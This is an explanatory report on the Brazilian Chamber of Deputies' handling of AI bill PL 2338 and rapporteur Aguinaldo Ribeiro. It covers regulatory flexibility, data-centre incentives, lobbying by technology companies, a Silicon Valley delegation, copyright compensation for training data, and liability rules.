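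Flexibility can also strengthen or weaken the law. A regulator that can add hiring tools to a list of high-risk systems one year might be able to exempt most of them the next, after companies complain. During the Senate debate, an article in Brasil de Fato described an attempt to stop regulators from designating any new systems as high-risk. A politician can therefore praise flexible rules to both business leaders and rights groups, even though the two may expect different laws.

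Besides the question of democracy, there is a practical question of whether the regulators can do the work. Dora Kaufman, who studies AI's social effects, supported flexible regulation at the 16 September hearing because each new version of the technology brings new risks. But she doubted that the ANPD or any other central agency could know enough to regulate every sector, and wanted sector agencies and ministries to decide instead. She also wanted the law to give Congress ways to supervise the executive, which would answer part of the democratic objection. However, her plan for many separate regulators would make Ribeiro's symmetry harder to achieve.

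Companies would lose some certainty. Suppose a lender spends two years building a credit-scoring system. Credit scoring is not on the Senate's high-risk list, but a regulator then adds it. The lender would now need an impact assessment, more documentation and a process for human review. That may well be the right result for borrowers, but the lender would reasonably want notice.

Goudinho told the committee that criteria such as "harmful potential" and "reversibility" were too general for companies to tell how regulators would apply them. He asked for minimum standards in the law, including scales for the severity or probability of harm, and for a safe harbour that would presume companies comply with the law if they follow recognised technical standards. IBM has an obvious interest in this, and a generous safe harbour could let companies substitute paperwork for safety. But he is right about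 the vague criteria, which would also make it hard for a rejected job applicant to show that a company broke the rules.

Much of this uncertainty comes from rules that nobody has written yet, rather than from rules that might change. Renan Gaya, an official at the ministry of public management, proposed making the preliminary risk assessment compulsory but simple, and giving the authorities up to two years to publish the method before the law took effect. Ribeiro could use the same approach for other duties.

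A living law would work best if it kept the bans, people's rights and the criteria for high risk in the statute, and let regulators update the list of uses and the technical standards, with a notice period for new duties. Article 19 is an example of why technical detail belongs outside the statute. Kaufman pointed out that it refers to a widely recognised international standard for identifying synthetic content, and that no such standard exists. A regulator could correct that mistake in months without Congress having to pass another bill.

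### Competitiveness and data centres

At the September 2025 summit, Ribeiro said the challenge was to protect citizens, attract investment and preserve national sovereignty. He called this a strategic decision for the country rather than for one government, and criticised Brazilian politics for rarely discussing the future, according to Strickland and colleagues.

His most specific proposal concerns data centres. At a press conference at the seventh Brasília Summit, on 17 June 2026, he urged the Senate to vote quickly on Redata, a set of tax incentives for them. The government first introduced Redata through a provisional measure, a decree that takes effect immediately but lapses unless Congress approves it in time. The measure lapsed, and the Chamber passed a separate bill to replace it. Sobreira reported that Ribeiro had asked Rodrigo Pacheco, who introduced the AI bill, to champion Redata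 in the Senate and had also appealed to the Senate's president, Davi Alcolumbre.

Ribeiro kept the incentives out of PL 2338 because the Chamber had already voted on them openly. This was sensible, because investors would otherwise have had to wait for senators to settle arguments about facial recognition and copyright. Keeping the incentives separate from the AI rules also makes it harder for companies to argue that a tax break requires weaker rules.

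His other recent appearances add little detail. In late June he told British and Brazilian insurers that AI and cybersecurity were "a global challenge", according to PB Agora's *Em fórum internacional, Aguinaldo Ribeiro debate inteligência artificial e cibersegurança* (2026). In August PB Agora quoted him saying that Brazil could not miss its opportunity in the digital economy. PB Agora also reported that he promoted Brazil as a global reference in AI at MIT on 3 December. The site credits its MIT photo to a press office and used a handout photo for the Brasília events of 25 November, so the flattering framing may come from his own team.

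Ribeiro makes his case for competitiveness more clearly in the Câmara dos Deputados transcript from September 2025. He said Brazil processed at most 20% or 30% of its data at home, and he suspected the real share was lower. He argued that speeches about sovereignty were useless unless the federal budget paid for infrastructure.

Brant agreed that infrastructure mattered but warned that building data centres in Brazil would not be enough. A foreign company can store data in Brazil and still have to obey courts in its home country. Tax incentives may bring servers to Brazil, but Brazilian control over the data also depends on who owns the servers and which laws bind the owner.

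## Who has lobbied over the bill in the Chamber, and how has Ribeiro responded?

Lobbying by large American technology companies is the best documented in the Chamber. Brazilian industry and startups want rules that cost less to comply with, while artists and news publishers want to keep the copyright chapter in the Senate's version of the bill. Ribeiro has attended hearings with all sides and travelled to California to meet AI companies. He has asked detailed questions about copyright but said little about liability, and he doesn't appear to have spoken publicly about the lobbying.

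### Visits to deputies' offices

The main evidence comes from *How Big Tech Lobbying Shaped Brazilian Lawmakers’ Positions on AI Rules*, an investigation by the Brazilian fact-checking organisation Aos Fatos. Its reporters listed lobbyists for Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and used the freedom of information law to get the Chamber's records of their visits. They counted at least 83 visits between 20 May 2025, when the special committee opened, and October, or roughly four a week. The lobbyists visited the offices of 15 committee members, as well as leadership offices and hearing rooms.

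The true number of contacts is probably higher, because visitors can walk freely once inside the building. But some visits may have had nothing to do with the AI bill, because in the same months Congress was also dealing with tax incentives for data centres and a bill to protect children online. For example, the deputy Jadyel Alencar was the rapporteur of the children's bill when three Google lobbyists visited him on 10 June.

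Lobbying is legal in Brazil, but lobbyists don't have to disclose their clients, spending or meetings, as they do in the United States. A bill to regulate them has been in Congress for nearly two decades. Agência Pública's *The block party* (2025) cites a count by the news outlet Núcleo of 75 government-relations professionals at 15 large technology companies. A civil society representative complained to Aos Fatos that civil society representatives could go to the Chamber once, at their own expense, while the companies were there every week.

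Aos Fatos concludes that committee members acted in the companies' favour after meeting their lobbyists. Its examples vary in strength. On 2 September 2025, Vitor Lippi met Nicolas Robinson Andrade, OpenAI's head of public policy for Latin America. The same day, Lippi warned the committee that investment can move between countries, an argument Andrade had made in June. Lippi's office replied that he had held these views for years and that the meeting took place at 5.30 p.m., after the hearing, in which case it could not have prompted his warning.

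Adriana Ventura, one of the committee's vice-chairs, received OpenAI's chief economist on 30 September, the same day she argued for fewer restrictions on AI in public security. She belongs to Novo, a free-market party, so she may well have held that view anyway. In July, an OpenAI lobbyist had visited her on the day she asked the committee to invite a list of experts. One of them, the professor Juliano Maranhão, later questioned at a hearing whether training AI on protected works violates copyright. Influencing who speaks at hearings could matter more than influencing one deputy's speech, but the shared date doesn't show that OpenAI suggested Maranhão. Ventura's office did not reply to Aos Fatos before publication.

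The best evidence of influence concerns the children's bill, because a change in the text matched a request from companies. Alencar accepted suggestions from Google and Meta in his report, and removed or altered passages on the platforms' duty of care. He replied that meeting companies doesn't mean siding with them, and that he also talks to academics, civil society and public authorities.

There is no equivalent evidence for the AI bill, because Ribeiro has not filed a text to compare with the companies' requests. Aos Fatos also doesn't compare the deputies who received lobbyists with those who didn't. Companies tend to visit politicians who already agree with them, so agreement after a visit is weak evidence that the visit changed anyone's mind. The 83 visits do show that the companies had far more regular access than a small organisation could afford. That is a good reason to regulate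 lobbying even if no deputy changed position.

Aos Fatos doesn't report that any lobbyist visited Ribeiro's office, but it doesn't name all 15 offices, so his could be among them. It includes him in its investigation because of a trip to the United States.

### The Silicon Valley trip

From 22 to 25 September 2025, Ribeiro visited AI companies in and around San Francisco with a delegation from the Free Market Parliamentary Front, a caucus of legislators. The most detailed account of the trip is *Comissão especial sobre IA. Visita ao vale do silício. Relato de reuniões* (Consbras São Francisco, 2025), a cable to the foreign ministry from Brazil's consul-general in San Francisco, Ronaldo Costa Filho. The Intercept Brasil published the cable.

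Ribeiro, the bill's rapporteur, went with Canziani, the committee's chair, and Ventura, one of its vice-chairs. The group also included his sister, Senator Daniella Ribeiro, legislative consultants, think-tank staff and officials from three state governments. Executives from the bank BTG Pactual and a company called Pax took part, and another bank, Itaú, hosted a dinner for the delegation.

Canziani told Aos Fatos that the front organised the trip and covered the travel costs. She had earlier said on social media that the Chamber did not pay, without saying who did. A mission can be official even if the Chamber doesn't pay for it, so this is compatible with Ribeiro's declaration of the trip as an official mission, though Aos Fatos contrasts the two. In her statement, Canziani didn't explain where the front got the money. The source matters because banks have a direct interest in the bill,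 which currently leaves credit scoring off the high-risk list. There is no evidence that the banks paid for the travel, but the front could settle the question by publishing its accounts.

The delegation met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the first day. Ribeiro later published a report on the trip. According to Aos Fatos, it describes OpenAI comparing AI to electricity to show how large a change the company expected. The group also visited Apple, the chipmaker Nvidia, xAI, Palantir, the robot maker 1X and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

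Apple had no objections to PL 2338. Costa Filho linked this to the company's decision not to develop foundation models, the large models that other products run on. Apple was worried about another bill, PL 4675/2025, which would impose duties on large digital platforms. It warned against copying the European rules and preferred flexible supervision by Brazil's competition authority.

Anthropic's head of global affairs, Michael Sellitto, gave the advice most relevant to Ribeiro's report. When the delegation asked, he suggested that the law concentrate on areas no agency supervises, since health, finance and data privacy already have regulators. By that reasoning, rules for medical tools might be redundant, but rules for hiring tools might still be necessary because hiring has no sector regulator. Anthropic also wanted safeguards for frontier models and a requirement that, before commercial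 release, testers try to make a system behave dangerously (red teaming).

Anthropic already did red teaming, so the requirement would burden it little and might burden less careful competitors more. The requirement is still a good idea. Costa Filho noted that OpenAI had similar internal policies. He argued that writing such duties into Brazilian law and requiring reports to the security authorities would neither keep these companies out of the market nor harm startups that build on their models. His argument is a useful answer to the claim that regulation drives AI companies away, although it covers only a few safety duties, not the whole bill.

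The consulate's technology section and Brazil's finance ministry arranged a meeting for the legislators at Credo AI, an AI governance startup. Its executives described the consulting market that AI regulation creates, and discussed how to allocate risk, audit systems and make training datasets transparent. According to the Consbras São Francisco cable, the legislators found this particularly useful for revising the bill. More rules could bring Credo AI more customers.

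The delegation also heard a sceptical view of investment in AI from Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford. He said that data centres were a bubble and that only two or three developers of frontier models would survive. Nvidia, whose chips are used in data centres, stressed the value of storing government data within the country. Ribeiro had made a similar point two weeks before the trip, so his interest in data centres did not start with Nvidia.

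The cable doesn't describe any meeting with artists, publishers or groups that campaign for stricter rules. The legislators told the companies that they wanted to balance innovation with reducing risk and did not intend to harm Brazilian startups.

### Who spoke at the hearings

The public hearings were more balanced than the trip. Rodrigues and colleagues sorted the guests at 11 of the hearings by sector. On average, 33.1% came from companies and business groups, 27.7% from government and 21.6% from civil society. The study gives 15% for academia, but its figures for the individual hearings average 17.6%, which also brings the total to 100%.

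These are averages of percentages, so a hearing with four guests counts as much as one with eight. The study's tables also leave out the hearing of 10 September 2025 on generative AI and copyright, where five of the seven speakers came from unions, associations and non-profit organisations. Including that hearing would raise civil society's average to about 26% and lower the private sector's to about 30%.

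The committee heard from the private sector and civil society mostly on different subjects. Private-sector guests made up two thirds of the hearing on national competitiveness and half of the first one on infrastructure. Civil society had no guests at either, or at the second hearing on infrastructure, even though data centres can affect local communities and the environment. But it supplied 80% of the guests at the copyright hearing on 9 September. Rodrigues and colleagues did not check whether any groups that appeared as civil society represented corporate interests.

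Balanced hearings only partly make up for unequal private access. At a hearing, a guest speaks in public for about ten minutes and opponents can answer, but when a lobbyist speaks in a deputy's office, no opponent is there to correct them.

### Payment for training data

Copyright was one of the most fiercely disputed issues at the hearings. Article 65 of the Senate text requires companies that use protected works to develop AI to pay the rights holders. Article 64 deals with prohibiting such use, and both articles add to the disclosure duty in article 62.

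Most technology companies told the committee that they cannot license so much material in advance, according to Rodrigues and colleagues. They prefer an electronic opt-out, in which website owners use a machine-readable notice, such as a robots.txt file, to tell developers not to train on their content. They would also tie payment to the commercial use of a system's output instead of to training, or organise it collectively.

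An opt-out is easy for developers but puts the work on authors. A songwriter whose lyrics appear on fifty other sites cannot edit those sites' files the way a newspaper can edit its own. Brant, who represented the government, told the September hearing that rights holders reported poor results from the European opt-out because they had so little power against the companies. He said OpenAI had stopped answering emails from the newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* about a possible agreement, but was still collecting its content about 45,000 times a month despite a paywall. *Folha* is suing OpenAI.

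The journalists' federation, Fenaj, wants companies to be required to pay when they train AI on journalists' work. It said Brazilian journalism lost 10,982 formal jobs between 2013 and 2023, about 18% of the total. Those losses explain why journalists fear another loss of income, though generative AI arrived too late in that decade to be blamed for them. Carla Egydio, of the digital news association Ajor, argued that the cost would fall mostly on large foreign companies that can afford to pay. She asked for collective bargaining, because otherwise only the biggest publishers could negotiate.

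Victor Drummond spoke for Interartis, an association of 3,000 actors and other performers. He wanted AI companies to pay associations like his, which would distribute the money to artists. During the pandemic, he said, 1,200 members asked for help, many of them to buy food, and the association could help only a little over a hundred of them. He presented the payment as compensation for lost work, so it would not depend on tracing each performance through a model.

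Sérgio Branco, of the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro, made the best case for a lighter rule. Under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, the law that applies is that of the country where an author claims protection. If Brazil charges too much for training, companies can train elsewhere without paying and still sell the result to Brazilians. Branco would allow text and data mining without a licence unless the author opts out or the material is behind a paywall. He would also treat an output that substantially copies a protected work as an infringement, even if the training was lawful.

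Brant replied that companies could train abroad under an opt-out rule too. He is right, but a duty to pay gives them a stronger reason to do so. Ribeiro could reduce the problem by applying the duty to any company that sells a system in Brazil, wherever it trained the system. Brazil would then have to enforce the rule against foreign companies, and some might withhold products.

Ribeiro called the risk of training abroad very relevant and said companies had probably already captured much of the material. He was most concerned about small authors. According to the Câmara dos Deputados transcript, he feared that companies would license famous works that sell and leave out "the tiny one", and he wanted a formula to prevent this. Collective bargaining would address much of his concern, as long as the associations distribute the money fairly.

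He also asked whether the artists wanted a licence for training followed by a second, compensatory payment, and how anyone would collect it. He recalled that someone at the previous day's hearing had compared tracing a model's sources to identifying the butter and eggs in a slice of cake. He understood that it was possible to trace the sources a system uses when it searches the web, but perhaps not those used in its training.

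Cortiz had just explained that a trained model can't easily calculate how much of an answer came from one document, but a system that looks up sources while answering can. He cited ProRata, whose chatbot gives each source a percentage. Egydio suggested separate ways of funding journalism for training and for search results. Ribeiro could adopt that distinction, with collective compensation for training and payments by source for searches. Payments by source would help newspapers most, since people who read an AI summary often don't click through to the article.

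Ribeiro's firmest commitment was a narrower one, that the law must guarantee that people who create a work remain its authors even after selling the rights. This responds to Branco's warning that article 65 pays rights holders, who may be record companies or publishers rather than creators. But being recognised as an author doesn't entitle a person to a share of the money.

While summarising Fenaj's case, Ribeiro also mentioned keeping provisions of the Senate text "that we need to respect". It is unclear whether he was endorsing them or reporting Fenaj's view. He admitted that he didn't know what to do about search engines and journalism.

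The question was still open almost a year later, when Congress's Social Communication Council, an advisory body, held a debate on the bill on 3 August 2026. The council's president, Patrícia Blanco, said it was waiting for the Chamber committee's report, according to Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026). Branco again supported transparency about training data and warned against discouraging Brazilian developers. Senado Notícias' *Debate sobre IA discute regras sobre remuneração a produtores de conteúdo* (2026) reported that participants also discussed paying journalists and other producers for material that AI tools use.

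### Liability and compliance costs

Civil liability rules determine who compensates people harmed by an AI system. The Senate text mostly relies on existing law. Consumers would bring claims under the consumer protection code, which generally doesn't require them to prove the company was at fault. Other victims would bring claims under the Civil Code and special laws, and courts would consider how autonomous and risky the system was. Judges would have to shift the burden of proof to the company when the victim is in a weak position or when the way the system works makes proof too difficult.

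That last rule could decide many cases. A rejected job applicant can't inspect the software that ranked her, so she would probably lose if she had to prove exactly how it discriminated. The rule also raises companies' legal costs and gives them a stronger reason to keep good records. Aos Fatos lists increased liability among the provisions that conflict with large technology companies' commercial interests.

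Companies also disagree about who in the supply chain should be responsible. Some speakers at the hearings compared a foundation model to an engine and a finished product to a car, and wanted separate rules for each. If a Brazilian startup sells a legal chatbot built on a foreign model, neither the startup nor the model's developer would want to pay for problems the other caused. Clearer rules on responsibility would help startups more than a general promise of light regulation.

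Brant wanted developers to bear some responsibility when their systems generate criminal deepfakes of public figures or company brands. He argued that a social network may not know that a video is fake, whereas a generative system receives the request to make it. Reporters Without Borders went further and asked that developers have a duty to prevent harmful, non-consensual deepfakes.

Ribeiro believes a person is behind everything AI creates, which suggests he favors making users responsible. But he didn't say whether developers should also pay compensation or discuss the burden of proof, so his plans for the Senate's liability chapter are unclear.

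The argument about compliance costs is partly about investment. Andrade said in June 2025 that investment would flow to countries with favourable regulation. OpenAI (2025) told The Intercept Brasil that it was following PL 2338 and that its talks with governments include infrastructure and investment. A company has considerable bargaining power when it discusses possible investments with a government whose rules it wants to influence, even if it never makes a threat.

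Brazilian industry has a somewhat different interest because many factories and shops will buy AI systems instead of developing them. They want fewer assessments and reviews of the tools they use, and in the Senate their confederation also opposed duties towards workers. Startups worry about fixed costs, since a compliance lawyer is a much larger expense relative to size for a firm of ten people than for a firm of ten thousand. An opinion article in Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) argued that the design of the rules determines who bears their cost. It cited more than thirty European founders and investors who asked in 2025 for a pause in the deadlines of the European Union's AI Act because they lacked practical tools to comply.

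This is a better argument for guidance, templates and longer deadlines than for removing protections. At the hearings, some public-sector speakers wanted duties that reflect an organisation's capacity, while some companies and specialists preferred uniform rules. Other proposals included a conformity seal for small firms and shared public computing infrastructure for startups. These would help small Brazilian companies without exempting Google or OpenAI.

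### Ribeiro on the lobbying

Ribeiro came closest to mentioning lobbying at the September hearing. Bia Barbosa of Reporters Without Borders had just blamed late pressure in the Senate for article 77, which covers online content. Going through his notes, Ribeiro called the article part of the "Big Techs Amendment", but he did not criticise the companies.

Ribeiro also said that the Chamber builds a report together and that the report comes to belong to everyone. In his view, there is no good or bad text, only the text that passes. This means he may accept a provision he dislikes if it brings enough votes. It also gives well-connected groups a reason to lobby the other deputies on the committee, whose votes he needs.

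Aos Fatos published replies from Lippi, Alencar and Canziani, but none from Ribeiro. It named only Ventura's office as not having answered, so it is unclear whether Ribeiro declined to comment. He has already published an account of his meetings in California. He could do the same for his meetings in Brasília and publish, with his report, a list of the companies, unions and other groups that he and his staff met about the bill.
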